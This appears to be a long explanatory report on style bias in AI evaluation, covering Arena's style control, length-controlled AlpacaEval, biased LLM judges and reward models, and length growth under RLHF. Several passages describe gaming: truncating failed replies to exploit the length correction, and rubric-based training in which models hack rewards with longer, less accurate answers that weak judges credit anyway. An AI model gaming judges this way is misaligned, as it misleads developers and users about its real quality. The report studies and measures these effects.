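In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the features. LMArena used Gemini 2.0 Flash to read each conversation and classify the tone of the model's replies into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. It told Gemini to judge only how the replies were written and ignore whether the subject was happy or sad.

| Tone | Win rate against neutral replies | Coefficient |
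|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 63.7% | 0.029 |
| Positive | 58.6% | 0.015 |
| Neutral | – | −0.026 |
| Negative | 36.1% | −0.043 |
| Very negative | 54.0% | −0.003 |

The raw win rates may overstate the effect of cheerfulness, because cheerful replies could also have been longer or have come from stronger models. The coefficients estimate the effect of tone after controlling for model, length and formatting. The largest tone coefficient is less than a fifth of the length coefficient, which was 0.238 in this regression. When LMArena left out length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042.

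Emojis had a coefficient of −0.004, so they seem to have had no effect beyond that of the reply's tone. This doesn't quite contradict the claim, which Surge AI attributed to Arena's leaders, that voters like emojis. A reply full of emojis will usually count as very positive, so the tone term may already account for their appeal.

Oddly, very negative replies beat both neutral and merely negative ones. Voters may have been responding to the correctness of the answers as much as to their tone. In LMArena's examples, the very negative reply bluntly but correctly calls a trick question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge nonsense, while the merely negative reply corrects the user's wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong.

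Under the new adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. That version of Llama had already caused a dispute, and it is the kind of case style control is meant to address. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to add the version that Meta had released to the public.

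### How Arena handles style now

A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from early 2025 still shows style control as a second column beside the main rank, with a preview of Grok 3 first in one and third in the other. By August 2025, style control seems to have become the default view for chat. In an entry for that month, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the ranking for models with web search would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style had different effects in search and Arena wanted to study them first.

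If the effect of length differs between chatting and searching, it may also differ between Arena's visitors and office managers, so the firm should estimate its own coefficients rather than borrow Arena's.

Arena now publishes two versions of each of its rankings for text, image input, search and documents, one with style control and one without. It doesn't list a separate version with sentiment control, although LMArena said in 2025 that it would soon add this to every category.

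Arena uses the same technique to correct for influences unrelated to style. Since March 2026, it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. In these votes, it found that people favoured the reply on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model by the same maker. In May 2026, it added a term for each effect. These corrections are much less controversial than the one for length, because people don't generally think a reply's position affects its quality.

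LMArena has released the program that calculates its rankings, including the style extension, as free software. The firm could run it on its own votes and add a feature that LMArena doesn't use, such as how many words office managers underlined in each reply.

### An earlier correction for LLM judges

LMSYS credited the idea partly to AlpacaEval, a test with no human voters. It sends 805 fairly simple requests to a model and has an LLM judge compare each reply with one from a fixed opponent model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) set out to repair the version in which GPT-4 Turbo was both opponent and judge.

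Asking a model for longer replies could raise its score. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible", it won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary replies. It won 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

Their solution was to ask what the win rate would be if both replies had the same length. They fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

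log-odds = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the difference in strength, as in Bradley–Terry. The length term applies the tanh function to the difference in length, which flattens the largest differences, and multiplies the result by a coefficient. The thousandth extra word therefore counts for less than the tenth. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder for the opponent than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all 805 requests gives the corrected win rate. Unlike in Arena, each model has its own length coefficient.

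| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original score | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected score | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original score | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected score | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the advantage for GPT-4 Turbo but only part of it for Claude 2.1. In the corrected ranking, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were a little over half as long as the opponent's, rose 20 places, while several open models with long replies fell eight places.

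The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an improvement that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena had no style control at the time, and its voters also favored long replies. The closer match therefore shows that the LLM judge had favored length even more than people did, not that the corrected score measures substance.

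A correction like this creates a new way to game the score. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's replies, kept the ones that were much better than the opponent's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The regression then attributed the failures to shortness and predicted good results at equal length, which raised the score for the altered set from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes failures to the model before length, reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the original 3.7%.

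The method has held up better than the benchmark. LMSYS applied the same kind of regression to human votes later in 2024, but AlpacaEval's opponent and judge date from 2023. Today's leading models would probably beat that opponent on most of the 805 requests, so their scores would bunch near the top, and the judge would be weaker than the models it was grading.

### Is style a distortion or part of quality?

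People who want to adjust for style can cite AlpacaEval, where adding one sentence to the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo by 14 points without adding to the model's knowledge. If a ranking is meant to measure capability, this effect makes it worse. It also gives developers an easy way to climb the ranking, as the Llama case suggests, and users end up with longer, more cheerful replies that are no more accurate.

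The opposing view is that readers always get substance and style together. An office manager who prefers numbered steps may prefer them because they are easier to follow while typing. LMSYS itself says that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Longer replies also often contain more substance. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes the reply both longer and better. Similarly, Scale AI's adjustment for loading time lowers the rank of models that reason before answering, even though those models did better on its harder requests.

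The disagreement is partly about cause and effect. LMSYS calls length a confounder, an outside factor that distorts a comparison, but admits that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable" mediator, a route by which the model's behaviour affects the judge. But if the new version writes two more sentences and they allow the manager to repair the backup, length is a desirable mediator. The regression works the same way in both cases, so somebody has to decide beforehand which routes are legitimate.

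Liu (2026), a blog post about 98,000 usable comparisons from Arena's published data, offers some evidence on how far length is a proxy for quality. Liu tried to predict each winner from 11 style features alone. Given one random win and one random loss, the prediction ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When he included only pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other, that figure fell to 58.5%. The coefficient for word count fell by 76%, because much of the apparent appeal of length had come from strong models that also wrote more.

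Arena's formula already accounts for that because it includes each model's strength, but it doesn't account for differences between replies from the same model. A model may write more when it knows more about the question, and the length coefficient then includes the effect of that knowledge on the votes.

Liu goes further than his figures when he concludes that formatting decides the winner among evenly matched models and that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". A prediction that is right 58.5% of the time leaves most of the outcome unexplained. Style did predict the winner of close contests better than the models' identities did (53%), but Liu had chosen those contests because the models' records were nearly the same.

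### Why replies A and B don't settle it

Suppose 60 of 100 managers prefer reply B, the padded one, to reply A. The headings may have impressed them, or they may have found the numbered repair steps easier to follow than reply A's single paragraph. The votes, word counts and formatting are identical in both cases, so the regression gives the same coefficients and adjusted result. The adjustment removes a distortion if the managers were only impressed by the headings, but if the numbered steps were easier to follow, it removes something that helped.

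Suppose reply A competes with the five-word reply "The backup disk was full." Reply A wins easily, because it also explains how to repair the backup. LMSYS's formula gives a relative length difference of 52 ÷ 62, or 0.84, compared with 0.48 between replies B and A. With a single length coefficient, the formula therefore deducts about 1.7 times as much from reply A for its useful words as from reply B for its padding.

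The formula has the opposite problem with replies C and D. Reply C is full of jargon, but it has 60 words and no formatting, so its measured style is almost the same as reply A's. If managers reject it because they can't understand it, the formula counts the whole loss as a lack of substance. Any votes that reply D wins with its false explanation also count as substance. "Controlled for style" only means controlled for the features somebody chose to measure, and Arena's four original features were better suited to detecting padding than the dense writing that users complain about now.

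The firm should therefore look at both figures. The raw win rate is more relevant to choosing which version to give its customers, provided that its raters resemble those customers. A large gap between the raw and adjusted figures is a reason to read some of the longer replies and see what the extra words add.

### Rewriting one reply in several styles

The firm can separate the explanations by controlling the replies itself. It takes reply A and prepares versions that differ in one respect at a time:

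| Version | Content | Length | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reply A as written | Cause, repair and last backup | 57 words | Paragraph |
| 2. Numbered | Same | About 57 words | Repair steps in a list |
| 3. Padded | Same | About 160 words | Paragraphs |
| 4. Extended | Same, plus how to prevent another failure | About 160 words | Paragraphs |

Managers' votes between versions 1 and 2 show the effect of the list, and their votes between versions 1 and 3 show the effect of padding. Versions 3 and 4 have the same length, so a preference for version 4 must come mainly from the added advice. If managers reject the padding but like the advice, the firm has learned that they want the content of longer replies rather than the length itself. A positive length coefficient in its ordinary votes would then be a poor reason to mark down a long reply.

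These comparisons are an experiment, whereas style control relies on differences that happened to occur between replies. LMSYS acknowledged this weakness of style control in 2024 and said it planned randomised trials of length and formatting. The firm would need to rewrite replies to many different requests, since managers might want a list for a repair and a paragraph for an explanation. Developers can use the same kind of rewrite to test an LLM judge.

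A model asked to pad reply A may drop the date of the last backup or add a false claim, so the engineer has to check that versions 1 to 3 contain the same facts. Some changes of style also alter the meaning slightly. For example, a numbered list makes it clear to the manager that the order of the steps matters, which the paragraph conveyed only with "then".

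## Testing automated judges against human preferences

Whenever the software firm changes its assistant, it has to recruit office managers again to find out whether they prefer the new replies. A reward model or an LLM judge could compare thousands of replies in an afternoon, but it is useful only if it tends to choose the replies that managers would. The firm can check this by changing one thing about a reply, such as its jargon, and seeing whether the change affects the judge's choices and the managers' choices in the same way.

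### How automated judges reach a verdict

Human ratings are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, as Soumik notes in *Judging the Judges* (2026). In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paid human raters $1,000 per 1,000 comparisons, while in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts from recent LLM judges.

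A reward model scores each reply separately, so the order of the replies can't affect the result. The logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the chance that one reply is better.

An LLM judge usually reads both replies together and writes its verdict as text. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their judge to answer "Response 1", "Response 2" or "Tie" and then justify the choice. A developer can change an LLM judge's standard by editing the prompt, without the retraining a reward model would normally need.

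### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features that are common in AI replies. Their examples answer a question about the health benefits of exercise:

| Feature | What the rewritten reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Uses more words than it needs | One short sentence about exercise grows to several lines |
| Structure | Uses a list where prose would do | Three benefits become a numbered list |
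| Jargon | Uses unnecessary technical terms | "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization" |
| Flattery | Agrees with or praises the user | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" |
| Vagueness | Mentions many things without detail | Exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being" |

The study used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The questions for flattery were generated to include an opinion that a reply could agree with. The questions for vagueness were about research on language technology, where a good answer has to be specific.

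GPT-4o wrote a reply to each question, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original, because rewriting can also change the tone or fluency.

This makes the pairs more alike but doesn't isolate the feature completely. In the paper's example for length, the longer reply also adds facts, such as how many minutes to exercise, and uses harder words. The appendix prints a prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for removing list structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that prompt, the results for structure are unreliable.

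Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. Paid raters in the US and UK judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness because the questions needed expertise. The researchers knew what the study was testing, so their labels are weaker evidence of what ordinary readers prefer.

The paid raters often disagreed. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so it can't fall below 67%. For length it was 72%, so only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear winner had a unanimous vote. Three raters choosing at random between two options would be unanimous 25% of the time. That comparison is rough because the raters could also choose a tie, but the majority label for any one length pair is still weak evidence. Raters agreed more on vagueness, where about 57% of the votes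 were unanimous.

### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair, the paper records a 1 if the judge prefers the version with the added feature and a 0 if it doesn't. It does the same for the human majority. The two measures are:

skew = average of the judge's 1s and 0s

miscalibration = average of |judge − human majority|

Skew is how often the judge chooses the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A good judge would have a miscalibration of zero and the same skew as the human raters. That skew needn't be 50%, because people may have good reasons to like or dislike a feature.

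Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. The disagreement rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for structure. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

The jargon result is the most relevant to the office manager. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. At those rates, the models and people would disagree on about 49% of pairs if their choices were unrelated. A miscalibration above 50% therefore means that the reward models' choices between plain and technical wording predicted people's preferences no better than chance.

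The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. A developer who has tested one kind of judge can't assume that the other has the same faults.

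### What the judges learned from their training data

All four reward models learned from Skywork, a collection of preference comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these comparisons and found that when only one of the two replies used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can therefore predict these choices slightly better by giving higher scores to replies with lists or jargon.

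In ordinary pairs, the reply with technical terms may also come from a model that knows more. The rewritten pairs largely remove that advantage. On those pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models had apparently learned to treat the features as signs of quality and kept doing so when the features no longer indicated quality.

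The training data is a plausible source of the problem, but this comparison doesn't prove it. A lean of 54.4% towards jargon is small, and the study didn't train a second set of models on balanced data to see whether the preference would disappear.

Labels from an AI model can cause the same problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of Gemma, an open Google model, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages flattery, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight. One remedy is to stop the fitting process from giving a positive weight to any behaviour the developer considers undesirable.

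### Training on contrasting pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with further training. They took comparisons in which neither reply had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing reply. They kept the same winner, so the feature appeared only in replies the model was supposed to score lower. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature and added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon.

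Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models choose the better reply, hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, which could easily be chance. It rose by about four or five points for structure and flattery, which could also be chance. The researchers attribute the rises to overcorrection, since the models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did. The training pairs always teach the model to avoid a feature, so a developer should first check that the model favours that feature more than people do.

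The team also trained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together. The jargon skew fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. These results come from fixed sets of replies. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a judge can push a model trained against that judge towards another bias, which tests on fixed replies can't detect.

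### How newer judges differ

Research on LLM judges in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on two faults, a preference for longer replies and a preference for a reply because of its position. Lukassen and colleagues repeated those tests and several others on two older judges and five from 2026. They sent each original pair twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed anyway. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed beyond that:

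| Judge | Order swapped | Worse reply padded | Better reply padded | Emotional tone added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 3 | 19 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 35 |

The order of the replies hardly affected the newer judges' choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favour padded replies, while the newer judges penalised them. A test that pads only the worse reply would not reveal the newer judges' bias, because a judge that penalises padding would choose the better reply for being unpadded rather than for its quality.

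Some of these changes may not be mistakes. In the padding test, both replies were correct but one was clearer, and padding the clearer one could make it the worse of the two. One of the angry rewrites begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and an office manager would probably prefer the calm version too. Lukassen and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the rewritten pairs, and they acknowledge that only human judgements could settle this.

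The tests also covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. A typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 LLM judge, but all eight were sensitive to the order of the two options. A developer can remove that effect by asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities.

Formatting still affects many LLM judges' choices. Soumik gave five of them pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the humans at 53%. Two annotators are too few to establish what people like, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people strongly preferred structured replies. The firm would need to ask its own managers which format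 they prefer.

Studies also disagree about whether automated judges prefer longer replies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length and the verdicts of 21 judges. Soumik found that three of those judges, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, clearly preferred longer replies. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, in which the replies differ in many ways, while Soumik used pairs in which the longer reply only elaborated on the shorter one. A low correlation across ordinary pairs therefore doesn't rule out a preference for padding when the content is equal.

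*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' scores for correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones had overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. On other questions, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the writer of the right answer began by saying they weren't entirely sure. Training on such scores would reward a model for sounding more certain than it should.

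### A procedure for checking a judge

The firm should start with about 100 requests from its customers and a reply to each that its engineer has checked. To test for jargon, it uses the double rewriting method to prepare a plain version and a technical version of each reply, and the engineer checks that both contain the same facts. It prepares separate pairs in the same way for any other feature it cares about. If it uses pairs in which one reply is already better, it should add the feature to each reply in turn, because testing only one side can hide a fault, as it did with padding.

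Next, at least three office managers evaluate each pair without seeing the automated judge's verdict. If the managers disagree with each other on a quarter of the pairs, the firm can't expect the judge to agree with them on nearly every pair.

The firm then shows an LLM judge every pair in both orders. A simple rule is to accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie, but this can discard correct verdicts. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs where one reply was clearly better, Soumik found that the rule lowered the accuracy of all five judges, by up to 11 percentage points. The firm should keep both verdicts so that it can see how many ties the rule created. A reward model needs to score each reply only once.

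Sending a judge some pairs twice in the same order shows how many verdicts change by chance. But a consistent judge can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was highly consistent on repeated pairs but favoured one position by about 12 percentage points.

The firm can now calculate skew and miscalibration for each feature. If the judge favors Markdown more than managers do, the firm can remove the formatting from both replies before judging them, unless it is testing the formatting. It can also change the prompt. In Soumik's tests, asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced but didn't eliminate its preference for Markdown.

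The whole check needs repeating whenever the model or its prompt changes, because the result for one prompt doesn't carry over to another. Soumik raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5% by combining a more detailed prompt with the order swap. Repeating the check takes little extra work, since the same human labels and rewritten replies can be reused.

### Ten pairs from replies A and C

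Suppose the firm tries the calculation on ten pairs before preparing the full set. Each pair contains reply A and a version of reply A with some of reply C's wording. In the invented votes below, 1 is a vote for reply C's wording, and 0 is a vote for reply A's wording or a tie.

| Pair | Wording from reply A | Wording from reply C | Managers | Judge | Disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the backup disk was full | its target ran out of space | 0 | 0 | No |
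| 2 | the job that deletes backups older than 30 days | the 30-day retention sweep | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | old copies | old snapshots | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | turn that job back on | turn the sweep back on | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | free some space | clear the old snapshots | 0 | 0 (tie) | No |
| 6 | start the backup again | rerun the backup | 1 | 1 | No |
| 7 | your last complete backup | the last good backup | 1 | 0 | Yes |
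| 8 | two nights ago | two runs before the failed one | 0 | 0 | No |
| 9 | Both phrases from pairs 2 and 3 | Both replacements | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | All eight phrases | All eight replacements | 0 | 1 | Yes |

In pair 5, the judge chose reply C's wording in one order and reply A's in the other, so the firm recorded a tie. The results are:

managers' skew = 2 ÷ 10 = 20%

judge's skew = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%

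miscalibration = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%

The judge's skew of 50% is 30 points higher than the managers', even though it might look neutral. With these skews, unrelated choices would agree on 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50% of the pairs. The judge and managers also agreed on 50%, so Cohen's kappa is zero. If the firm used this judge, it would choose reply C over reply A, as pair 10 shows.

A bad judge can look accurate if skew is the only measure. Suppose another judge chose reply C's wording only in pairs 1 and 8. Its skew would be 20%, the same as the managers', but it would disagree with them on pairs 1, 6, 7 and 8, so its miscalibration would be 40%.

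Ten pairs are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to assess a judge. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% interval around a miscalibration of 50% would run from about 24% to 76%. With 100 independent pairs, the interval would run from about 40% to 60%. All ten also come from one reply, so they mostly show how the judge treats a few storage terms.

### When people are misled

Miscalibration is calculated as if the human majority were correct. That is reasonable for jargon, because the office managers are the readers and know which wording they find easier. But the majority's preference is a poor test of whether a reply is true. If most managers preferred the false reply D to the true reply A because D was reassuring, a judge that chose A would count as miscalibrated.

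People also share some of the judges' preferences. In a test of spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a preference for longer replies among both people (12.9%) and LLM judges (17.3%). If the extra length added nothing, reducing the judges' preference to the human level would still leave most of the bias.

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with expert preferences on MT-Bench and with objectively correct answers on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching the experts but 20th at identifying correct answers. The two tests contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference from correctness, but a developer relying only on MT-Bench would have overestimated how well that judge could spot errors.

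The firm therefore needs labels from the engineer as well as the managers. The engineer supplies pairs in which one reply is true and the other is false but at least as polished, such as replies A and D, and the judge has to choose the true one using the server's logs. A judge that passes the managers' test but fails the engineer's can still help with style, as long as something else checks the facts first.

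## Training a model towards better style

A judge that can compare two finished versions of the assistant may still be unsuitable for training one, because a bias that changes only a few comparisons in a hundred can, over the course of training, change nearly every reply the assistant writes.

### How a slight preference for length grows

The growth in reply length starts with people's choices. In the human comparisons used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), people chose the longer reply about 58% of the time.

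A reward model can exaggerate people's preference for longer replies because length is much easier to detect than quality. The ordinary reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained agreed with people on 81% of the pairs where they chose the longer reply, but on only 57% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. These figures imply that it scored the longer reply higher in about 65% of all pairs. Another reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2, did so in about 69%.

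Reinforcement learning can amplify the preference much further. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The assistant writes several replies to the same request, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. When the replies are about equally good, length can decide which ones score above average.

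Developers usually limit how far the assistant can move from the original model. They deduct a KL penalty, which grows as the assistant's choice of words departs from the original model's. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible result of training changes the odds of a long reply rather than a short one as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal replies 58% of the time, and a reward model learns exactly that preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 58% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.58 ÷ 0.42), or 0.32. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer reply by about 25. An assistant that used to write the long and short versions equally often would then write the long one 96% of the time. If the reward model had learned a 65% preference instead, the figure would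 be 99.8%.

Real training may stop well before this point, but the calculation shows how people's slight preference for longer replies can produce an assistant that almost always writes them.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of the problem. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the paper found that raters tended to choose longer replies, that models trained with RLHF learned to write longer ones, and that the extra length could raise their benchmark scores.

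Zhao and colleagues later found that a reward model's scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Some newer reward models have overcorrected and favour short answers. Other researchers have seen replies grow longer in training that used no human preference comparisons.

### Words that people slightly prefer

Human feedback may also contribute to the overuse of particular words. As evidence, Clark and colleagues cite two papers by Thomas Juzek and Zina Ward, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025) and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

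A slight preference for a word could make an assistant use it much more often, even if raters don't notice the word. Suppose a reply with "delve" beats an otherwise identical reply without it 52% of the time. After training with β = 0.1, an assistant that had used the word in half of such replies would use it in 69% of them.

This is a better explanation for a popular word than for a phrase like "verified red", which few raters would choose over plain English.

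### Length penalties

The simplest remedy is to deduct a fixed amount for every token:

new reward = original reward − λ × number of tokens

The developer chooses λ, the penalty per token. A uniform penalty is a problem because it ignores what each token contributes. It penalizes the date of the last complete backup in reply A as much per token as the compliment in reply B.

A constant per-token length penalty assumes that the reward model's bias towards longer replies grows linearly with length. If the bias levels off after 100 tokens, a penalty large enough to correct it in short replies will be too large in long ones. The penalty may then train the assistant to leave out useful content.

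Zhao and colleagues tested a length penalty with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on pairs of winning and losing replies. They used each reward model to pick the winner in 8,000 pairs, then trained an assistant on the results. A version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 227 tokens per reply with the penalty and 254 without it. Its length-corrected win rate fell slightly with the penalty, from 58.6% to 57.7%.

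### Reward models corrected for length

Another approach changes the reward model itself. An earlier method, ODIN, gives the model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and trains them to be separate. Like a length penalty, it assumes a linear relationship between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues wanted to correct the bias without assuming the shape of that relationship.

Their method has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up the length bias. They then train a small second model to predict the reward model's score from the number of tokens in a reply alone. Any part of the score it predicts correctly must be related to length, because it has no other information.

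The final stage trains the reward model to match human choices while making its scores as unrelated as possible to the small model's predictions. The bias changes as the reward model learns, so training switches between the two models every eight steps.

This table shows the results for assistants based on Qwen2.5-7B. Their opponent was the same model before DPO, and GPT-4 judged the replies.

| Reward model used to label the pairs | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Tokens per reply |
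|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.7% | 58.6% | 254 |
| With length penalty | 62.9% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 63.2% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Bias fitting | 67.3% | 62.2% | 174 |

Bias fitting produced the shortest replies and the highest win rates. The corrected reward model scored the longer reply higher in about 57% of the human comparisons, while people preferred the longer reply in 58%. The correction had therefore removed the model's exaggerated preference for length.

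The test used fairly small models and a single automated judge, and nobody asked human readers which replies they preferred. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to want longer replies, in which case the correlation between length and reward shouldn't be zero.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, research by Bu and others found that balancing the lengths in the training data, or separating length from quality as ODIN does, made reward models less accurate overall. The failure rate more than doubled on requests where people wanted the longer reply. A manager who asks for a full explanation of a backup failure shouldn't receive a shorter answer just because most other managers dislike padding.

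### Contrasting training pairs

A developer can also retrain the reward model on pairs of replies in which only the rejected one has an unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this to reduce a preference for jargon and vagueness.

The firm could pair reply A with its padded version and label the padded one the loser. If every pair looked like this, the reward model might learn only that shorter replies win. The firm should therefore add pairs in which the longer reply wins because it contains something the manager asked for, such as advice on preventing another failure.

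The benefit may not show up when the developer tests the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Shen and others, who trained a reward model on contrasting instructions. Its accuracy on human comparisons changed by at most one percentage point, but people found the assistant trained with it more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. A single training run is only weak evidence that the contrasting instructions caused the improvement.

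### Rubrics that reward added content

A rubric can describe good writing more precisely than a set of preference comparisons can. During training, an LLM judge checks each reply against the rubric's criteria. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight available. Some rubrics also subtract weight for faults.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a reply can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. The firm's rubric has this problem. With equal weights, reply C scores 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71, even though the manager may not understand it, while reply B scores only 0.43.

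One solution is to group the firm's three compulsory criteria, so that a reply gets no credit for meeting only some of them. The group must have more weight than the other four criteria combined. If it counts as one item out of five, reply C scores 0.8 and reply B scores 0.2, which makes the problem worse. With a weight of 5, reply B scores 0.56 and reply C scores 0.44.

Rubrics can also encourage longer replies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. Across 12,956 criteria from 500 questions, those that rewarded a reply for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and those that required the judge to check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%.

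Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of content criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria on errors and unwanted content that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Replies became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

Judging with the rubric hid the ways training had made the model worse. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three leading models to compare the trained medical model with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

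These figures don't prove that the balance of the rubrics made the replies longer. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They didn't train a second model on rubrics with more weight on faults, but they suggest doing so as a next step. Four of the firm's seven criteria already concern what a reply should leave out, but the firm would still need to check what happens when it trains on them.

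A weak judge also gives credit for content that isn't there. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical replies, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly awarded credit early in training and 65% later. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept a reply that contained only one of two things a criterion required.

*MetaRubric* (2026) tested for this kind of mistake by deleting the passage that was supposed to have earned the credit, and the judge sometimes still gave the credit. Removing the undeserved credit could move a reply's score from above its group's average to below it, so GRPO would discourage the reply instead of encouraging it.

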